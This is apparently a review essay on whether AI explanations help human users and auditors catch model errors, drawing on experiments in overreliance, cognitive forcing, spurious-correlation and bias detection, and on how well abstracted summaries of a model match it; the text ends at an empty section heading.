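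Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

Specialists have done better with explanations. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found that explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without them, averaging their accuracy on melanomas and harmless moles. This shows that explanations can improve on a bare prediction, but not whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. Some kinds of explanation help people catch errors under particular conditions.

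### How general the effect is

Analyses that pool many experiments mostly measure accuracy, which can stay the same while people accept more wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from nine articles and found an overall benefit from AI help that includes explanations, according to Haag (2026) in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Marusich and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence that explanations often add no benefit beyond the AI's prediction. Both readings can be true if the benefit comes from the prediction.

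Haag's analysis supports this reading. It covered 27 articles and made two comparisons, one with 4,589 participants and one with 7,706. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone. Experiments with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. But the types Haag compared were weights and similar displays, examples, and descriptions of what would change the answer, so the results apply only indirectly to the fluent arguments of language models.

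In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. This is encouraging for expert auditors, but the average does not separate losses caused by accepting wrong answers from those caused by rejecting right ones.

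The best evidence on written reasons therefore comes from individual experiments. In most of them, reasons increased agreement with wrong answers or lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, in tasks as different as choosing drugs, examining moles and answering factual questions. One exception is *Engaging with AI* (2025), in which written explanations made only a small difference to how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, and that difference could have been due to chance.

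Most of the experiments used language models that developers have since replaced. Marusich and colleagues gave newer models the same instructions, and the text they produced was similar enough to the older models' that the researchers expect people to respond in much the same way. Newer models are wrong less often, so auditors who trust their reasons will be misled less often, but they will also have fewer chances to learn to recognize convincing arguments for wrong answers.

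## When explanations help people catch errors

In some experiments, explanations help people catch an AI's errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh, often subconsciously, whether checking an answer is worth the effort. If an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, more people should check. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online.

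### Finding the way out of a maze

Participants saw a maze with four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in an earlier trial were right 83.5% of the time, so neither people nor the AI had a clear advantage. Participants learned the correct answers during practice but got no feedback during the test.

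Some people saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

The line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it made them do so less often in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. People can easily solve a small maze without help, but searching a large one takes far longer than tracing a line across it.

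The second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right." These described the same route, but readers had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Like the red warning about oddly laid-out apartments, the colour showed people where to look. But a program that can colour the illegal part of a route could also reject the route without human help, so this result provides little evidence about errors that only a person can recognise.

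In one of the other two studies, raising the reward for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, though the highlighted line had a larger effect. In the last study, people could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. People apparently valued an explanation more when it saved them more work.

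### What a check is worth

These results fit a simple rule, in which a person checks an answer when

perceived chance of an error × gain from correcting it > effort of checking

Someone who thinks the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, and who would gain 10 cents by correcting an error, should spend up to 2 cents' worth of effort on a check. An explanation can change both the effort and the perceived chance of an error, as these invented figures show:

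| What the person sees | Perceived chance of error | Value of checking | Effort of checking | Does the person check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 20% | 2 cents | 3 cents | No |
| Explanation that makes checking easier | 20% | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | Yes |
| Explanation that makes checking easier but also persuades | 10% | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | No |

The explanation in the last row halves the effort of checking, but it also halves the perceived chance of an error, so the person still accepts the answer unchecked. An explanation that persuaded people without saving them any work would lead some to skip a check they would have made if given only the answer. Many of the written reasons that language models produce may have this effect.

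The rule is a simplification because people can also ignore the AI and do the task alone, an option that Vasconcelos and colleagues include in their framework. In their studies, they varied effort and reward but tried to keep trust constant, so they did not test what happens when an explanation changes how likely people think an error is.

In *Adjust for Trust*, lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

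The rule also predicts that people will check less as models improve. If the perceived chance of an error falls from 20% to 2%, a check that was worth 2 cents is worth 0.2 cents. People would keep checking only if explanations became ten times easier to check or the gain from correcting an error became ten times as large.

### When the right answer is unclear

In the maze studies, explanations helped only with the hardest task. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a prediction from a model that was right about 74% of the time, and roughly half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the prediction.

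The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest possible value of *a*, because at least a fifth of people must choose the most popular of five professions. A score of 0 means that everyone chose the same profession, and 1 means that choices were split evenly among the five, as expected from random guessing. The 14 biographies that the model got wrong scored between 0.10 and 0.66, so the share of people who chose the most popular profession ranged from 92% down to 47%.

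For easy biographies, people accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw the highlights. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions than people without them. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the model, but not for accuracy. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the model's wrong answer more often than people did without any AI.

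The two results are compatible because the tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, and a line through a wall is plainly wrong. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several answers seem plausible. Highlighting "patients" and "university" shows which words influenced the model, but not whether the person is a physician or a professor.

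The rule therefore needs another term, because checking is useful only if it exposes the error:

perceived chance of an error × chance that checking exposes it × gain from correcting it > effort of checking

In the table's second row, a check was worth 2 cents and took 1.5 cents of effort. If the person expects to recognise only half of the errors, the check is worth 1 cent, which is less than the effort it takes. An explanation that saves effort will not help much if readers cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

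### Checking a disclosure or judging the case

An auditor may find a complete disclosure harder to check than the decision it describes. Suppose an auditor can judge a refused loan application from the applicant's bank records in 15 minutes, but needs an hour to trace it through a model with dozens of interactions. An auditor with little time would probably either judge the application without the disclosure or accept the model's decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

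Part of the effort is needed only once. An auditor who spends eight hours learning how a model works and then reviews 400 decisions adds just over a minute to each. Tracing each applicant through the interactions still takes time, though software could do some of that work.

A more serious problem is that the disclosure may help auditors check whether the model followed its rule, but not whether its decision was right. The maze explanations exposed errors because every wrong answer came with an illegal step, such as a line through a wall. The loan table lets an auditor confirm in a minute that the model applied its rule, but the model also follows that rule when it approves a loan that ends in default, so the table doesn't expose the error.

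Some faults would be as easy to see as that line. If the table deducted points for a characteristic that lenders may not legally consider, an auditor who knew the law would see the violation without predicting who will repay. Disclosure is likely to help most when auditors have a clear standard like this and can find the relevant line quickly.

### Answering before seeing the AI

Researchers have also tried to get more people to check the AI's advice by changing when and how they see it. Some designs have people answer before they see the AI's answer, and others make them wait for it. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing, because they push people to think before they accept an answer.

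*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ways of showing explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people follow less of the AI's correct advice.

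The evidence seems to conflict on whether it helps people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Seeing the model's weights no longer did harm once people had priced the apartments themselves, and physicians in the dermatology experiment deferred to the AI less when they gave their own diagnosis first. But participants in the hiring experiment also answered first, and written reasons still swayed them. The doctors who accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high had also answered first.

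These results conflict less than they seem to. Testing whether answering first helps requires comparing it with seeing the advice first, as the dermatology experiment did. In the hiring experiment and *Adjust for Trust*, everyone answered first. Those two studies show that answering first does not eliminate overreliance, but overreliance might have been worse without it.

Answering first also addresses only one cause of overreliance. By the time the advice appears, people have already judged the case, so they save little effort by accepting the advice without thinking. If the AI's answer differs from theirs, they know to check. But they still have to decide which answer is right, and they may abandon their own if they trust the AI or find its reasons convincing. Answering first should therefore work best against errors that people miss because they never looked closely at the case.

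Forming a judgment first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions made physicians more accurate if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. An auditor looking for errors might accept this drawback more readily than a doctor who wants the best diagnosis. Auditors would also do well to judge a whole batch of cases before opening the disclosure, because in the early apartment trial, people who saw the model's weights after each estimate soon began to make estimates closer to the model's.

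An AI can also respond to a person's own reasoning instead of recommending an answer. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* compared the two approaches in an investment task. The AI that built on people's reasoning led to slightly better outcomes, but it required more effort and offered fewer new insights.

### Partial explanations and differences between people

A partial explanation, another kind of cognitive forcing, gives people some of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this design in experiments published in 2025. De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt capable of reasoning for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. This resembles the result with the biographies, where the design also helped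 least when people could not work out the answer themselves. A partial disclosure might encourage an auditor to think through a simple lending rule, but would probably do little for someone who already could not follow how a model's inputs interact.

The details of a forcing design can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to find errors in AI-written plans and drafts. They missed errors least often with the "Assumptions" design and most often with the "WhatIf" design. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no other two designs differed significantly in overreliance.

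Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy demanding thought, and De Jong and colleagues found a similar pattern. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence in their hardest mazes that this trait changed the effect of explanations. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high one. The last two studies tested ordinary explanations, so they do not directly contradict the results on forcing. Still, choosing auditors who enjoy demanding thought would not reliably solve the problem.

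All these designs take time, which is hard to justify in workplaces that reward speed. De Jong also warns that people may learn to dismiss repeated prompts, as they do repeated computer warnings. Most experiments last a single session, so they cannot show whether a forcing design would still work after months of use.

### Adapting explanations to trust

*Adjust for Trust* also tested explanations that depended on how much people trusted the AI at that moment. When trust was above 8 out of 10, people saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When trust was below 5, they saw reasons in favour of the answer. The researchers analysed cases where people's first answer differed from the AI's.

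When people's trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and made final decisions 8% to 20% more accurate. Supporting explanations shown when trust was low reduced the rejection of right answers by 13% to 31%. Both kinds of explanation helped less when they appeared with every answer. The researchers suspect people paid less attention to counter-explanations they saw every time.

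Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In the science task, making people wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high, even with no new information.

This method would be hard to use in an audit. People had to report their trust after every problem, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone. They also learned the right answer each time, which auditors rarely do. And a complete disclosure states why the model approved an applicant, so someone would still have to come up with counter-explanations, which are reasons to doubt that the applicant will repay.

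### Evidence in place of reasons

Showing people evidence about the case, instead of an argument for the answer, could give them something to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on factual claims and either accept each verdict or call for more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on. Some people also saw written reasons for the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

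People rated the documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less, the documents. The people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore be the least likely to look at the evidence against it.

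The experiment suggests that written reasons can distract people from evidence. It does not show how much access to evidence reduces overreliance, because every group had access, but an early trial suggested that easy access matters too. Participants in that trial concentrated so much on the documents that they often ignored the AI, and the researchers changed the task and added a time limit to make them consider its output. Fewer people look at evidence when they have to click through to another site. Warren and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

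For a lending audit, the equivalent evidence would be the applicant's payment records and the outcomes of similar loans. Auditors would need this evidence as well as the disclosure.

### Formats for radiologists

Specialists may be able to check reasons that would mislead a novice. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 real patients from short descriptions and scans. Some had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

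| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

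The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped the radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but the evidence for this is weak. Radiologists who saw those reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have raised the radiologists' accuracy even if they were no better at judging its advice. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed many informative cases.

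The reasons at least did no obvious harm in this study, whereas in the dermatology experiment they made lay people much less accurate when the AI was wrong. But only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so this study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The list of five diagnoses seems to have done more harm, although the AI also made more errors in that format and got different cases wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. A complete disclosure could have a similar effect on auditors, who may work through everything the model considers without asking what else it should have considered.

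## Whether explanations reveal faults in a model as a whole

An auditor who doubts one loan decision can check it against the applicant's file. Judging the lender's model as a whole is harder. The auditor has to find a pattern across thousands of decisions, most of which may be sound, and often doesn't know what kind of fault to look for.

The fault may not appear in the cases the auditor opens. If a bad rule affects one applicant in 50, an auditor who reads accurate explanations of 20 randomly chosen decisions has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing the rule applied, and would need to read about 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A complete disclosure removes this problem, since the loan table shows the late-payment rule whether or not anyone in the sample paid late, but the auditor still has to recognise the bad rule among the reasonable ones.

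The usual measures of reliance don't apply to this task, so researchers ask people to rate a model or name what is wrong with it. Most of the experiments use partial explanations, so when people miss a fault, the reason may be the explanation rather than the reader.

### A model that looks at the background

If every bird in a set of training photographs appears against the sky, a model can learn to recognise sky instead of birds. Researchers call such a misleading cue a spurious correlation. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced this fault by placing all the birds in front of skies and all the dogs in front of bamboo forests. The resulting model could label pictures of empty sky as "bird" and pictures of bamboo as "dog" with 97% accuracy.

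They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, a model's guesses at the breeds, and heat maps of the image regions that had influenced each guess. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Three different methods produced the heat maps:

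| Model | Median rating with each kind of heat map |
|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4 and 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2, 2 and 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1, 2 and 1 |

With each kind of heat map, most testers said that the model relying on backgrounds had not focused on the part of the picture they expected. They leaned against recommending it, but less firmly than they did for the mislabelled model, and some still recommended it. The heat maps had exposed the fault, so the problem was how the testers used this information.

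People judged the mislabelled model mainly by its predictions. They apparently gave more weight to wrong answers than to wrong reasons. This is a problem for auditors, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give right answers until an unusual case comes up. But the two faulty models differed by only about one point on a coarse scale, and the study was small.

### Knowing what to look for

The testers did not know which fault to expect. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether that mattered. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated sound and faulty dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious cues.

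Some saw only predictions and others saw one of three kinds of explanation. These were heat maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on features that someone has chosen to test, such as stripes. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
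|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty model conclusively, and only when people knew about the possible fault.

The table supports a slightly different reading. Among people who had not been warned, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they had some effect. With concept scores, the warning lowered both models' ratings by a point, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The warning may therefore have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two models apart, though medians are too crude to settle this.

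Tests without human participants suggest why unknown faults are hard to find. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital's tag to all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. Concept scores exposed the models' reliance on the tag if someone thought to test for it. If the list of concepts included only medical ones, the scores of the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Heat maps, by contrast, often highlighted the tag even when the model was not using it.

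These two early studies cover image models and approximate explanations. A complete disclosure of a simple model would list every input, so an auditor would not have to guess that a hospital tag mattered. For more complex models, researchers have begun to automate the search for such cues. *UNMASK* (2026), for example, screens text models for cues that still sway predictions when they contradict the correct label. Several more recent experiments with people focus on unfair treatment, a fault auditors can name in advance.

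### Looking for unfair treatment

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard for checking whether a job recommendation system treats groups fairly. They generated 10,000 artificial candidates and built in several disadvantages, such as giving women, and candidates aged 54 or over, two fewer skills on average.

The dashboard scored each group on four fairness measures and combined them into an overall score. One measure, the impact ratio, divides a group's success rate by the most favoured group's rate. If the invented lender approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women would be 45 / 60 = 0.75. People often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

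Thirty-five human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers each chose a characteristic they considered important, such as gender, and tried to name the group that fared worst on it. Forty-two named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically repeating the characteristic ("gender") instead of naming a group. In all, 40% failed to give a clear, correct answer, even though the dashboard displayed each group's score and they did not have to calculate anything. Because participants chose the characteristic themselves, the result does not show how often people would overlook each built-in bias.

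Most of those who succeeded did not understand the measures well. The median result on a test of what the scores meant and how the dashboard combined them was 40% before participants used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. These results did not predict who would name the right group, but time spent on the task did. How well participants thought they understood the dashboard depended more on their familiarity with fairness measures than on their test results. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and longer experience in HR did not help.

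An auditor usually has to explain a disparity as well as find it. One page of the dashboard showed how the candidates' characteristics were related, but only ten participants used it when asked what might have contributed to the bias they had chosen.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of whether people can tell which of a model's decisions depend on race. The models classified online comments as toxic or harmless. Six annotators read 48 comments with the words that had influenced the model highlighted, and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers measured the actual bias by replacing references to one racial group with references to another and recording how much the model's confidence changed.

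The correlation between perceived and actual bias ranged from 0.43 to −0.08, depending on how the researchers calculated the highlights. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. The best method removed words and showed how much the prediction changed, but not in which direction. Adding the direction lowered the correlation to 0.34, and four of the six annotators said that highlights without it were more helpful. The highlights that people found easiest to interpret had a correlation of only 0.12, so highlights that were easy to interpret did not necessarily help people judge the model's bias.

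The annotators judged individual decisions. To compare whole models, Wang and colleagues tested automatically whether the weight that explanations assigned to words about race, gender or religion could identify the fairest of several models. It could not do so reliably. Swapping the groups in a sample of comments and measuring the change worked better. An auditor who can run a model may therefore learn more about a suspected bias by testing for it directly than by reading explanations.

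### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, went further and broke an AI's bias down by input. Their 48 American participants, none of them experts, decided whether to parole people whose profiles came from real criminal records. The researchers altered the data so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants made some decisions alone, some with a simulated AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a chart.

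A red line on the chart showed the size and direction of the AI's overall racial bias, and bars showed how much each input contributed to it. A pop-up note described the practical effect of the bias from each input. In early trials, people understood the line and the bars but struggled with the note, so the researchers added a short introductory video. In the main experiment, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also rated the system harder to use with the chart than without it.

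The researchers measured fairness by how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups, ignoring which group came off worse. The first two rows of the table give their results in percentage points. The last row is a calculation of the average gap that chance would produce for someone who was right 60% of the time with every group, which was roughly the participants' overall accuracy:

| | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and chart |
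|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Daish and colleagues concluded that people made significantly fairer decisions with the chart than on their own. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. One lucky guess changes a person's accuracy for a race by 25 points when they judge four candidates of that race, as they did alone, but by only about 6 points when they judge 16, as they did with the chart. The gaps in accuracy would therefore have shrunk even if nobody had become any fairer. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the number of decisions would not significantly affect the results, but the gaps they found are no larger than chance alone would produce. The gap between men and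 women also shrank, although the chart showed only racial bias.

Another result has a similar problem. On average, 45% of a participant's parole refusals were correct when they decided alone, and 63% were correct with the chart. But half the candidates had reoffended and people working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. The 45% figure probably comes from giving each person's share equal weight, even if they refused parole only a few times.

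The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the chart improved fairness. It is also weak evidence about whether people would reject a biased model, because the participants were deciding about parole, not evaluating the AI. On average, they agreed with the AI's recommendations about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%).

### Data scientists with the model in view

The participants in the experiments with dashboards and parole decisions do not build models. But Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model that shows a separate curve for each input, which is close to a complete disclosure. The other five used a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to the predictions of a more complex model.

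The researchers had planted common problems in the data and asked questions that could lead participants to them:

| Problem | Subject of the question | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| The model misclassified some people | How to improve it, based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |
| Some missing ages had been filled in as 38 | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
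| The same information on education appeared twice | Education and income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer had three different names | Employer and income | 1 of 11 |

The question about 1994 almost stated the problem, and nearly everyone found it. In the last four rows, the question directed people to the right input without suggesting that anything was wrong with it, and they found the problem in only 11 of 44 attempts. For example, the false ages made predictions jump at exactly 38, but most participants missed the jump or did not recognise it as a fault. The problems may also have differed in difficulty. Because everyone had a tool, the study cannot show whether the tools helped.

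Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists, who tended to favour deploying a model despite noticing suspicious features, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones. More experienced data scientists did this less, which is some reason to expect professional auditors to do better.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) asked seven data scientists who built additive models at work to look for surprising patterns and edit the model. The study evaluated whether they found the editing tool usable, but did not measure how many faults they caught.

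None of these experiments specifically recruited people who audit or validate models for a living. All 118 participants in the dashboard and parole experiments, including the HR employees, were lay people when it came to models, and about half of the 200 people in the 2022 study of spurious cues had never trained a model. The data scientists are the closest substitutes for auditors, but building models is a different job from looking for reasons to reject them. Auditors also have more time. The dashboard's users spent an average of 17 minutes on three tasks, and those who took longer were more likely to find the disadvantaged group, though this may be because they were more careful.

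### Displays aimed at a named fault

People probably find a fault more easily when a display is designed to expose it. The concept scores and the dashboard both fit this idea. The concept scores revealed the hospital tag only when someone tested for it, and the dashboard let most users find a disadvantaged group even though they scored poorly on a test of what its measures meant. With heat maps and additive curves, people had to notice the fault themselves and decide that it mattered.

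However, auditors can miss a fault even when they know what to look for. In the 2022 study, warning people about spurious cues did not help those who saw heat maps or training images. Wang and colleagues' annotators always knew that they were looking for racial bias, yet some highlights gave them almost no help. The more successful displays gave auditors information closer to what they needed to know. Removing a word shows how much the prediction depends on it, and comparing approval rates shows which group is approved less often. If a display shows only which parts of the input a model focused on, the auditor still has to work out whether the cue changed the decision and whether the model should have used it.

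The idea still needs a test in which similar people look for the same fault, some with a general display and others with one designed to expose it. The 2022 study comes closest, but its explanations differed in accuracy as well as purpose. Comparisons between the other studies are even less certain because pointing to the lowest score on a dashboard is easier than finding false ages in a curve.

A display designed to reveal one fault can also leave others hidden. A fairness dashboard for the invented lender might show equal approval rates for men and women but not show that applicants can raise their scores by asking for a higher credit limit. An auditor could find that fault in the loan table, but only if they thought to ask what would happen if an applicant's limit changed while the debt stayed the same.

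## Shortening a disclosure by abstraction

A fairness dashboard is short because it leaves out almost everything about a model except how it treats certain groups. A developer could instead make the full disclosure shorter and easier to read by abstraction, which means describing the whole model but keeping only some features of its logic.

### What each method drops

A developer might start by leaving out minor inputs and rounding the weights. If the loan table deducted 0.5 points for each percentage point of debt instead of 0.4, an auditor could do the sum more easily. But an applicant with accounts averaging six years, four accounts in good standing, a debt ratio of 60% and no late payments has a real score of 50 + 12 + 12 − 24 = 50, which is above the cutoff of 45, so the applicant gets the loan. The rounded weight gives 44, which would mean a refusal. Rounding this weight lowers a score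 by at most 10 points, so it can only turn approvals into refusals, and only for applicants whose real scores are at least 45 but less than 55.

The lender could avoid such mismatches by using the rounded weights to make its decisions. Similarly, the two-input apartment model was a separate, simpler model rather than a summary of the eight-input one.

Another method keeps every input but divides the model into parts that a reader can study one at a time, as an additive model does with its separate curves:

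output = *f₁*(*x₁*) + *f₂*(*x₂*) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

An additive model, which sums a separate effect for each input, leaves out interactions between inputs. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, measured how much accuracy this loses on nine physics equations, chosen because their variables interact. Additive models explained between 23% and 76% of the variation in the outcome, while a model that could use any interaction explained at least 98%. Letting pairs of inputs interact raised the range to 84–98%, but the parts of the model then overlap, and a reader may have to study several of them together.

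Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose two rules that allow some interactions but keep a formula readable. The first is that a reader who understands one part can also understand a curve applied to its result. The second is that a reader who understands two parts can understand their sum, difference, product or ratio, as long as no input appears in both. Overlap matters because parts that share an input can cancel out. If one part of a score added a point for each year of account age and another subtracted a point, someone who read them separately would think that account age counted twice, although it would have no effect on the score. The loan table breaks the second rule, because the debt ratio has its own line and also changes the penalty for late payments. Of 100 physics equations, 86 fit both rules. Some of these are long, and Kacprzyk and van der Schaar doubt that limits on length capture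 how hard a formula is to understand.

A developer can also shorten a disclosure by stating what holds for most cases instead of describing every case. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a few inputs that largely settle a model's decision, whatever the values of the others. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant whose income is too low. Nearly everyone with that income is refused, so income alone explains this refusal well. It may not explain the lender's decisions in general as well, because debt may also matter for people with higher incomes. Income and debt together might divide applicants into groups, such as those with high income and low debt, in which almost everyone gets the same decision.

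Koriche and Bounia score a set of inputs by the chance that two random applicants who match on those inputs get the same decision. If the lender approves 90% of the applicants who match, that chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A summary stating that the lender approves these applicants omits the 10% it refuses and the reasons for refusing them.

Choosing inputs one at a time can also miss interactions between them. Suppose a lender approves people who meet exactly one of two conditions, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. Knowing whether an applicant meets one of the conditions would not help predict the decision, so a program that kept adding the most useful single input might choose neither. On neural networks, Koriche and Bounia's method, which looks for combinations, found the best set more often than a step-by-step search did, especially when larger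 sets were allowed.

None of these methods works well on the raw weights of a language model, which mean little to a reader. Researchers first have to find meaningful internal features and then group similar ones into named units. This grouping omits the differences between features in the same unit.

### How a high fidelity figure can hide a fault

Developers often judge a summary by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. Suppose the invented lender summarises its loan table but omits the interaction, so that every late payment costs 12 points. The summary matches the model on 970 of 1,000 applicants. The interaction affects only people who have both a late payment and a debt ratio above 50%, and there are 60 of them:

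| Applicants | Number | Summary matches model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment and debt ratio above 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

In all 30 mismatches, the model refuses a loan that the summary would approve, because the summary omits a penalty. If the doubled penalty is unfair, these are the 30 people who lost a loan because of it. An auditor who had only the summary and its 97% fidelity score would not know that the penalty existed.

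Reporting fidelity separately for different groups would help if someone chose the right groups. Suppose 200 of the applicants have debt ratios above 50%, and fidelity among them is 85%. That figure might not worry anyone, because the 140 without late payments raise the average. The developer can run both the summary and the model, so it could instead list all the mismatches and look for what they have in common.

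Fidelity also looks better when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If a lender's model approves 95% of applicants, the summary "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95% but doesn't explain how the model decides. A summary can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. If people with low incomes mostly live in certain districts, a summary based on income could closely match a model that actually uses the district.

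### Building an attribution graph

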